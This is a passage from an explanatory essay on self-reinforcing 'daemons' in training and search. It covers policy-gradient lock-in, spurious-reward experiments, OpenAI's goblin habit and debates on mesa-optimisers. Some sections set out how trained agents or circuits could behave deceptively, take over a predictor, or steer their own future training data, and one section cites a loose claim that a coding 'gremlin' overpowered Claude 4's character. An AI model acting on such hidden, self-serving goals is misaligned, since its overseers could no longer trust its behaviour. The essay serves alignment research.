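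The argument that gradient descent quickly removes harmful parts assumes fixed data, so it doesn't cover models that generate their own training data. This gap matters in practice because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming.

### What one lucky draw can do

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between option A, which pays 1, and option B, which pays 0.9. It keeps a score for each. If $z$ is B's lead (B's score minus A's), the model chooses B with probability

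$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The scores start equal, so each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A standard training method called policy gradient raises the score of whichever option the model chose and lowers the other. With step size $\eta$, choosing B increases B's lead by $2\eta(1-p) \times 0.9$, and choosing A reduces it by $2\eta p \times 1$.

If the step size is 1, a single draw of B raises its probability from 50% to 71%. B is the worse option, but its reward is still positive, and this method raises the probability of any drawn option with a positive reward. The model is now more likely to draw B again, and a second draw would raise B's probability to 81%.

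Even so, the average update favours A. On the first step, A is equally likely to rise to 73% or fall to 29%, which averages 51%. The same holds when B is far ahead. At 99%, each draw of B adds only 0.018 to its lead, while a draw of A takes off 1.98. In 100 draws A comes up about once, and B's 99 small gains add up to 1.78, which is less than that one loss. In general, the average change in B's lead is

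$$-2\eta\, p(1-p)(1-0.9)$$

This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, but it is about 25 times weaker at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. A model that has come to prefer B by chance will therefore tend to recover, but may take a long time to do so.

### When the worse option wins for good

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that a faster method, natural policy gradient, can lock in permanently. It divides each update by the probability $p$ of the chosen option. In the example, each draw of B therefore adds $0.9/p$ to B's lead, which is at least 0.9 however far ahead B already is. Three draws of B in a row raise its probability from 50% to 86%, 95% and then 98%. Multiplying B's probabilities across all draws gives a chance of about 39% that the model chooses B every time. The corresponding chance for A is about 41%, so the difference in payoff has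 almost no effect on which option wins.

In their own experiment, the better option gave a reward of 1 and the worse one gave 0. The researchers subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward, which made even the worse option's reward positive. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. With the smallest step size, 5% of runs settled on the worse option, and this rose to 14% and then 22% with the larger ones.

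Chung and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle", in which a bad update leads to worse choices, which lead to more bad updates. They proved that training reaches the best option if it keeps trying every option often enough, whatever the model currently prefers, and corrects the updates for the difference between how often it tries each option and how often the model would choose it.

A better baseline can also break the cycle. Engineers often subtract the model's current average payoff from each payoff. That average is 0.95 at the start of the example, so a draw of B counts as −0.05 and makes B less likely.

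| Method (step size 1) | Probability of B after one draw of B | Can B win for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 71% | No, but it can stay ahead for a long time |
| Policy gradient, average payoff as baseline | 49% | No |
| Natural policy gradient, no baseline | 86% | Yes |
| Natural policy gradient, average payoff as baseline | 48% | No |

Chung and colleagues found a case with three options in which the least noisy baseline could lock in the wrong option, while a noisier baseline always led to the best. This didn't fit the usual explanation for baselines, which was that they make updates less noisy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that subtracting the average payoff helps natural policy gradient by making its updates less aggressive, even though their noise stays unbounded.

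The trade-off between speed and safety is quite general. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies choices with fixed payoffs, where the method has no outside information about which option is best. It proves that such a method can be certain of reaching the best option only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Any faster method must sometimes fail. The faster methods always succeeded when the researchers replaced individual draws with exact averages, so the failures come from sampling. The researchers suggested combining several training runs as a remedy.

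Plain policy gradient is safer than researchers had expected. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it eventually reaches the best option at any constant step size, provided that no two options have the same average payoff. This can take a very long time, though. In a test with four options, all ten runs succeeded at each of the step sizes 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best option with a step size of 100, and three in ten were with a step size of 1,000.

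Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, reports an earlier result that with two options, the step size should be smaller than the difference in payoff if training is to waste little reward. The step size in the example is ten times too large by that standard. Lattimore proved, for a continuous-time approximation, that with more options the step size may have to be as small as the square of the difference, or roughly 0.01 in the example.

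The difficult case has two nearly equal good options and many bad ones. As training eliminates the bad options, both good ones gain probability, but unequally, and which one gains more is effectively random. By the time the bad options are gone, one good option has almost all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes Lattimore's conditions and gives a limit on the step size that is inversely proportional to the number of options.

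### Skills that wait their turn

Self-generated data can also hold a model back without locking anything in. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied models that have to learn several skills at once. A model that rarely succeeds at a skill rarely earns a reward for it. In their simplest case, if $J$ is the success rate, the learning signal is proportional to

$$J(1-J)$$

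In supervised learning, where the model sees the right answers, the learning signal is proportional to $1-J$, where $J$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, the signal in reinforcement learning is 100 times weaker.

The weak signal causes long plateaus only if the skills also interfere. The smallest example has two situations that call for different actions, and one weight favours the same action in both. If the model starts out slightly better in one situation, it improves there, and the shared weight makes it worse in the other. Once it has mastered the first, it has to learn the second from a very low success rate. About 20% of runs went through an extremely flat stretch.

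The plateaus disappeared when the researchers used separate networks, tried actions uniformly at random or trained on the right answers. With eight situations, runs went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

An early lead here affects what the model learns next, as in Wentworth's story, but the plateaus end. In the simplest case, the only stable end point is a model that has mastered both situations. *POPE* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why language models stall on hard problems, since training favours problems on which the model already earns some reward. The paper proposes guiding the model with human-written solutions so that it sometimes succeeds on the hard problems too.

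### The gremlin hypothesis

*Demons, Simulators and Gremlins*, a July 2025 post, suggests that on-policy training could produce daemons in language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects those that follow. The post calls a circuit a "gremlin" if it promotes tokens that later give that circuit more influence over the text.

Suppose a model gets a reward for writing good code. Training makes the tokens in that code more likely, along with earlier tokens that led the model to write it, such as a comment setting out a plan. By the same logic, training strengthens circuits that activate other useful circuits, and a cluster of them might come to keep itself active. This depends on the model having written the text itself, because the earlier tokens in another author's text may not activate this model's own circuits.

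The post speculates that a gremlin good at coding could overpower the friendly character that a company trained into its model, and suggests that this happened with Anthropic's Claude 4. It offers no measurements and calls the whole hypothesis "fairly loose and basically unfounded".

It does propose a test. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to break down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They could add or remove a feature at one point in a response and see whether the effect lasts. The effect should fade quickly for most features but persist for a gremlin. If models had more persistent features after reinforcement learning, that would support the hypothesis.

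The post predicts that removing a gremlin's feature at one point would make the feature more common much later. This seems backwards, because interrupting a self-sustaining pattern should make it rarer. A more basic problem is that many harmless features also persist. A model that has begun an answer in French will usually continue in French, and reinforcement learning might make useful features of this kind last longer. So the test could show that a pattern sustains itself within a response, but not that it gained strength in training at the expense of the reward.

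### Can a costly gremlin grow?

The commenter who wanted to see the mathematics asked whether a model with no gremlins could ever be unstable, so that a gremlin would form and keep itself active "at a slight cost in expected reward". The two-option example gives a partial answer. Let $q$ be the share of responses in which the gremlin is active, and $c$ the reward that it costs on average. If training could calculate the average update exactly, the gremlin's lead would change at each step by

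$$-2\eta\, q(1-q)\,c$$

This is negative whenever the gremlin lowers the reward. How well the gremlin keeps itself active doesn't matter, because the reward depends on the whole response and so already includes the consequences. A model without gremlins is therefore stable against gremlins that lower the reward, as long as the updates are exact and training can adjust the gremlin separately.

Real updates are noisy because they are estimated from a limited number of responses. Suppose a gremlin is active in half of all responses and lowers the reward by 0.01, from about 1. With no baseline, the average update reduces its lead by $0.005\eta$ per step, while luck moves the lead up or down by about $\eta$. Random moves partly cancel, so this reduction in reward outweighs luck only after about 40,000 steps. By then, luck alone would typically have moved the lead by about $200\eta$. With a step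 size of 0.001, that is enough to take the gremlin from 50% to 55% of responses. With a step size of 0.1, the gremlin would have taken over or vanished long before the lower reward made much difference.

This rough estimate fits the results on step size. A disadvantage much smaller than the step size hardly matters, and a good baseline makes any disadvantage matter more by reducing the effect of luck. A new gremlin would also start far below 50%. If it were active in one response in 1,000, its lead would be about −7, so it would need a long run of luck to become common.

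If a gremlin doesn't hurt the model's performance in training, training doesn't select against it, and chance alone can make it more or less common. One that does hurt performance could also spread if the same weights supported something useful, just as harmful mutations stay with a driving gene on the mouse chromosome. Training would then strengthen the two together, and the gremlin should become less common once small changes to the weights can separate them.

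### Incentives to change the data

A pattern might also earn its reward by changing the situations the model meets later. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). For example, the designers of a news recommender may want it to get more clicks only by showing articles that people like, but it might also get them by turning its readers into people who click on anything.

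One experiment used a simple game in which a choice that lowers a learner's payoff now raises it in the next round. A learner meant to maximise only its present payoff should avoid that choice. Some learners made it when the researchers added an outer training loop that compared learners over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. The loop selected learners that improved their own future circumstances, although no designer had asked for that. Moving learners between environments removed the advantage, because another learner then got the benefit.

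This differs from the gremlin in the commenter's question because changing the data actually improves the score that the outer loop measures. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the designers wanted that improvement.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe a more general version in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training, or the developers, to select it. Very different motivations can be selected this way. An AI might want reward for its own sake, seek reward to gain power later, or have a mix of habits that happen to score well.

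Selection can't distinguish between these motivations as long as they lead to the same behaviour, so the outcome also depends on which of them is more likely to arise. The model helps to sort the possibilities. Under it, influence over later tokens helps a gremlin only if the resulting behaviour makes the gremlin more likely to be selected.

### Random rewards and an old habit

Language models allow an unusually direct test of what happens when the reward gives no guidance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that had little to do with correct answers. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

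| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random rewards made the model write Python code in its reasoning more often, but they couldn't teach it mathematics. Before training, it already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to more than 90%.

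Code seems to have caused part of the improvement. When the researchers made the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards did little for most models from other families and made some of them worse.

A similar habit was harmful in another model, OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote code in 98% of its answers and got only 21% of those right. Rewards for correct answers or for the most common answer made the code rarer, but the other three rewards did not. When the researchers changed the format reward so that it also required an answer without Python, the model's score rose by 8.9 points instead of falling. The habit had survived because the original format reward did not penalise it. The theory predicts that a gremlin will survive if it does not reduce the reward,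 even if it makes the answers worse.

### Why would a coin flip favour anything?

The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and strengthens those that scored above the group's average. When coin flips set the scores, any answer is as likely to score above the average as below it, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a safeguard against large updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, clipping stops training from strengthening it further in that round.

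If clipping limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% of its starting value, a token that starts at 10% stops at 12%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which favours what the model already tends to write. In runs without clipping, which lasted 650 steps, random rewards did not reproduce the steady rise in code. Scores went up in some runs and down in others, depending on the random seed.

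Several papers dispute this explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test problems before. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers, and traces these shortcuts to particular layers of the network.

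Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that studies of this kind often compare the trained model with a starting score that is too low. Showing a model a few worked examples can improve its answers without any training, and they think reinforcement learning should at least beat that.

In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still considered the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The dispute is mostly about why scores rose. There is less dispute that training can strengthen an existing tendency without any useful reward, since Chen and colleagues also found that clipping concentrates a model's output on what was already likely. This finding matters more for the daemon question, because the flaw is in the update and favours patterns for being common, whether or not they are good. But a pattern doesn't have to do anything to create this flaw, and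 the one that benefited in Qwen's case was useful.

### Less variety, fewer second chances

Researchers measure the variety of a model's output by its entropy. A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10% has about 0.47 bits. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy when likely answers score better than unlikely ones, because it makes the likely answers even more likely.

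Less variety in the model's answers makes a mistake harder to correct. Suppose training compares a group of 16 answers to each question. If a better method has a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer, about 15% of the groups will contain it. If its chance falls to 0.1%, fewer than 2% will. Training can't reward the method in groups where it doesn't appear, however good it is.

But low entropy isn't always a sign of lock-in, since a model that has found the right answer should also give it consistently. Chen and colleagues note in their review that some researchers warn of "entropy collapse", while others have improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. In their own experiments, lower entropy did not by itself improve results. Researchers who measure entropy therefore need a second check, such as whether training from different starting points, or with more exploration, finds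 a better solution.

### How the goblins spread

The clearest public example of a habit spreading through a company's models comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The investigation pointed to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used it, but these contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The reward for the Nerdy style was part of the cause. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to be higher for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

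The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI's explanation is that a style learned under one set of instructions can carry over to others, and that the company had reused some of the models' responses as examples for later training. Playful answers earned rewards, and some of them contained goblins, so the model produced more of these. Some of those answers then became training examples, which strengthened the habit. A search of the training examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

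Training a model on its own responses doesn't by itself make a habit more common. If one response in 1,000 mentions goblins and the company picks training examples at random, about one example in 1,000 will mention them too. The habit spreads if the selection favours it, as a driving gene does. If responses with goblins are 10% more likely than other responses to become examples, and each new model copies its examples faithfully, the habit will be ten times as common after about 24 rounds.

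The goblin habit comes close to being a daemon, because it added to the data that later strengthened it. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the habit's growth came from reused responses and how much came directly from the reward. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, possibly because of the reused examples. But its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have contributed. There is also no evidence that rival habits competed, or that the goblin habit did much harm to the models' other work.

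OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. It was too late to make these changes before training GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its programming tool. People had noticed the habit because the words were so odd, not because any test score revealed it. A habit with a less distinctive vocabulary could have lasted much longer.

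## Would a more thorough search remove the problem?

A search that scored every candidate correctly and kept the best could not produce a daemon, because no candidate could affect which others the search considered. No practical search is that thorough, but several common methods make daemons less likely to form or easier to escape. These methods help much less against mesa-optimisers, since a trained planner with a goal of its own may be the best-scoring candidate.

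### Starting again from somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to rerun the search from random starting points and keep the best result. This undoes lock-in because the wall that trapped the first ball doesn't affect where the next one starts. If a daemon captures nine runs in ten, 22 runs give a 90% chance that at least one escapes, but if it captures 999 in 1,000, reaching the same chance takes about 2,300 runs.

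Restarting a small program takes little compute, but a company that trains a large language model can rarely afford even 22 full runs. Restarts also don't help when every run has the same flaw. If OpenAI had repeated its training with the reward that favoured goblins, the goblins would probably have appeared again.

Running many separate searches at once gives the same odds in less time, for the same total computing. But many parallel methods save effort by replacing the worst searches with copies of the best, which lets a pattern spread by being copied. Low mutation rates took over Avida's population this way.

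*Climbing Invisible Mountains* (2025), a short guide to search methods, recommends combining restarts with larger steps when a search space is full of traps. It also advises keeping a copy of the best candidate so far. This takes almost no resources and keeps that candidate from being lost, but it doesn't help the search find a better one.

### Climbing over the walls

Simulated annealing lowers the effective height of the walls. It accepts a step that raises the loss by $\Delta$ with probability

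$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$, the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. At a temperature of 1, a ball that has to cross a wall in a single step gets over a wall of height 5 about once in 148 tries. For a wall of height 10 it needs about 22,000 tries, and for one of height 20 about 485 million. Doubling the height of the wall squares the wait.

Annealing therefore deals well with small bumps, but a self-reinforcing loop can lead the ball to higher walls while the temperature is falling. In DaemonicSigil's run, the daemon took hold only after about 2,500 steps, so a search that had cooled by then would have used up most of its noise too early. Slower cooling makes the search take longer, and the noise that knocks a ball off one ridge can also knock it onto another.

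*Explore the Loss space with Hill-ADAM* (2025) proposes a search that deliberately climbs out of each minimum it reaches, increasing the loss until it has escaped, and then descends again. At the end it keeps the lowest minimum it found. This should work against pits, but the ball in Wentworth's fable is still creeping downhill and never reaches a minimum, so the search would never start climbing.

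In the comments on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth predicts that daemons can hide something from any imperfect search, which would include annealing. In the chemical example, heat already carries molecules over energy barriers, and the chance of crossing falls exponentially with the barrier's height, as it does in annealing. Life arose anyway, by changing the barriers. This example shows that accepting uphill steps isn't enough to rule out daemons, though it can't show that every annealed search will produce them.

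### Measuring the curve of the ground

Gradient descent uses only the slope. Newton's method also uses the curvature, and takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the slope along each direction changes with movement along every other. Suppose a valley floor has a curvature of 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent needs about 690 steps to cover half the distance to the lowest point. If the valley is a perfect parabola, Newton's method gets all the way there in one. It could therefore free a ball that is creeping along a straight, nearly level channel, though a winding channel would take more steps.

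Braswell (2025) points out in *Momentum Based Optimization Techniques on 2 Scales* that the memory needed to store the Hessian grows with the square of the number of variables. For the small GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the full Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up roughly 60 petabytes, so engineers have to use rough approximations instead.

Using curvature can even speed up a daemon's loop. One example is the ridge that pushes the ball a tenth further from its line at every step. Plain Newton's method would send the ball straight back to the line, because the ground there curves downwards and the method moves towards any point where the slope is zero, even the top of a hill. A common fix is to ignore the sign of the curvature, so that the method always goes downhill. On this ridge, that version doubles the ball's distance from the line at every step. A ball that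 starts 1 centimetre from the line is more than a metre away after 7 steps, compared with about 50 steps at the original rate. Millidge's claim that better optimisers are safer therefore doesn't hold for every improvement.

Slope and curvature are also both local, so a steep drop on the far side of a bump may not affect either of them at the ball's position.

### Could beings inside a program corrupt a perfect predictor?

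A more thorough search affects mesa-optimisers differently, because it removes one possible safeguard, that optimisation is too weak to produce such planners. Yudkowsky listed this safeguard first on Arbital, and it seemed to protect all the AI systems of the time.

The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that weighs every possible program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 20 bits longer counts for about a millionth as much. In 2016 Christiano argued that agents could take over even this ideal predictor. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to rebut it.

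1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
2. The beings realise that someone outside might be using their universe's output to make predictions.
3. They pick an important set of data that such a person might want to predict, such as a record of human behaviour, and try to make their universe output it.
4. Where they happen to pick the right data, the predictor gives their program more and more weight.
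5. At a crucial moment they change the output to serve their own goals.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, to show how short a program for a rich universe might be.

Cohen and Hutter reply that simulating the beings adds nothing useful to this explanation. The beings have to choose our world from some range of important worlds, and then the right place in it. A program that made the same choices directly, without simulating any beings, should be shorter and so get more weight. Christiano had suggested that a straightforward explanation needs a long program because it must specify where in the universe the data come from. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings' program has to specify this too.

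*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, simulate anyone who is using it. They would have to use approximations, as we would.

Cohen and Hutter's reply is plausible, because removing a step from an explanation usually shortens it. But nobody can measure the lengths of these programs, so both sides rely on judgement.

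### Rockets designed by someone else

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor used "daemon" in Yudkowsky's sense and asked whether an ideal agent would face a similar problem. In her example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but carry robots that serve the aliens' goals.

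Taylor found it odd that the agent would need the aliens at all. The agent is running the simulation, so in principle it can learn everything the aliens know and choose the best rocket itself. The danger arises only if the aliens know something the agent doesn't.

Taylor's example uses a hash function, which scrambles a string in a way that is hard to reverse. A rocket works only if the hash of its design begins with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial and error would take about $2^{100}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{30}$, but checking a design is easy. If the aliens already know some working designs, they can offer a treacherous one, and the agent will accept it because it has no other rocket that works.

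A commenter replied that real agents have limited time. An exact method might need $2^n$ steps where an opaque shortcut needs $n^2$. For $n = 50$, that is about $10^{15}$ steps compared with 2,500. Extracting all the information in the shortcut might take as long as running the exact method, so an agent short of time would have to trust the shortcut.

Twelve days later, Taylor partly changed position. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* argues that the most efficient agents will contain such subagents and use resources to control them. Taylor compares this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then find food, and anything that lived as a whale does would need its own defences against cancer. Using resources on these defences therefore doesn't put whales at a disadvantage.

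The defences could take a lot of resources if every level of an agent needs them. If each of seven levels adds 10%, the total nearly doubles ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$). One commenter questioned whether the defences would exist at all, since an agent might accept that its own subagents sometimes take over because it gains as much on average by taking over others. Another doubted that a well-built mind would have the problem, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

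### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

If too much computing power causes the trouble with Solomonoff induction, selecting for efficiency might prevent it. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that does a task can contain an agent with its own goal. A circuit here is a fixed network of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates it has.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't contain a daemon. Suppose that a circuit contains an agent that predicts well only in order to survive. Some of the circuit's gates must compute whether to predict well. Replacing them with the answer "yes" would make the circuit smaller, and the agent could no longer choose to predict badly. Turning this argument into a proof is hard, because the agent's reasoning might be encrypted, or so entangled with the useful work that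 no efficient method could separate the two.

Wei Dai gave a reason to expect the opposite. Evolution gave people a taste for food and friendship because working out from first principles how to leave the most descendants would take far too much computing. The smallest circuit for that task might also pursue such shortcuts, even where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and limited the original argument to agents that do the task as a means to something else, such as survival. An agent that simply likes what used to lead to success has no extra reasoning to remove. He thought such agents were more likely to arise but easier to catch by testing them in a wider range of situations.

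Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that even the smallest circuit can behave deceptively. The argument has two assumptions and three further steps.

1. Assume that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit is one that learns. It receives training examples as part of its input, searches for a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) and then runs it.
2. Assume that for at least one of these tasks, it finds a deceptive policy.
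3. Combine the tasks into one large task, in which chance decides which of the original tasks the circuit faces.
4. Require the same average score as before. The smallest circuit that achieves it is then the same learning circuit.
5. Whenever the bad task comes up, this circuit runs the deceptive policy.

The argument works because the demand for smallness applies to the circuit that learns, and not to the policies it finds.

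The main objection is to the first assumption. If favouring small size removes unnecessary reasoning, it should also replace the search with the finished policy. Hubinger answered that stored policies take up more room as the number of tasks grows, whereas a learner stays the same size. If each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a learner took 10 million, the learner would be smaller once there were more than 10,000 tasks. The critic accepted that a plain table of answers would become too large, but expected good rules of thumb to beat a learner.

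Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception or of search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single task misbehaves too. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. A later commenter under Christiano's question still called Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing", but asked whether selecting for smallness was itself at fault or an "innocent bystander".

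### Does training favour inner search?

Actual training isn't a search for the smallest circuit, so whether it tends to produce networks that search is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to think it does, known as the compression argument. Some tasks need very complicated behaviour, and training tends to produce simple solutions. A method for finding routes through mazes is much shorter than a list of the right turns for every maze, so training should be more likely to produce the method.

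Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is one of the shortest sorting programs, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 steps in a row and 100 million multiplications per step. Any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct rule. Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes.

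Wentworth replied that good search rarely means trying one option after another. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and these methods work on many kinds of problem. Vendrov would not call that search, since it compares only a few dozen possibilities. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the word "search", but it remains unclear whether general problem-solving requires few enough resources for a network to learn it.

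### Planning inside trained networks

Recent experiments show that training can produce planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game. The researchers could read its planned routes from its internal activity and change its behaviour by altering those routes. The network planned forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

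*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some channels (groups of units) store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a bad route and erase it. Deleting the contents of 59 of the channels that store directions reduced the share of puzzles solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% for 37 other channels.

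This is good evidence that gradient descent can find something like search, but Sokoban is close to the exception Vendrov allowed. It has few shortcuts, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network's routes also led to the targets, as its training rewarded. Neither study reports that the network had a goal of its own.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, a representation of "accountant" should cause the model to write "an" first. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest did this reliably. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models often identified a rhyme early but didn't write the rest of the line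 to fit it.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that finding a future word in a model's activity doesn't prove the model is using that activity to choose the word. In the largest models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the end of the first line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which were still relying on the word they had to rhyme with.

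Preparing for one word is much more limited than comparing many plans, so none of these language models is clearly a mesa-optimiser. The studies also cover only planning that a model doesn't write down, but a model that reasons in text can also search in that text.

The table compares how daemons and mesa-optimisers fare under each improvement to the search. It assumes that candidates can't tamper with their own scores.

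| Improvement | Daemon | Mesa-optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts, or many separate searches | Survives if it captures nearly every run | Can survive |
| Many searches that copy the best | Can survive, and may spread by copying | Can survive |
| Simulated annealing | Survives if the walls become too high for the noise | Can survive |
| Curvature | Can survive, and may grow faster | Can survive |
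| Scoring every candidate | Does not survive | Survives if it scores best |
| Finding the smallest circuit by exhaustive search | Does not survive | Disputed |
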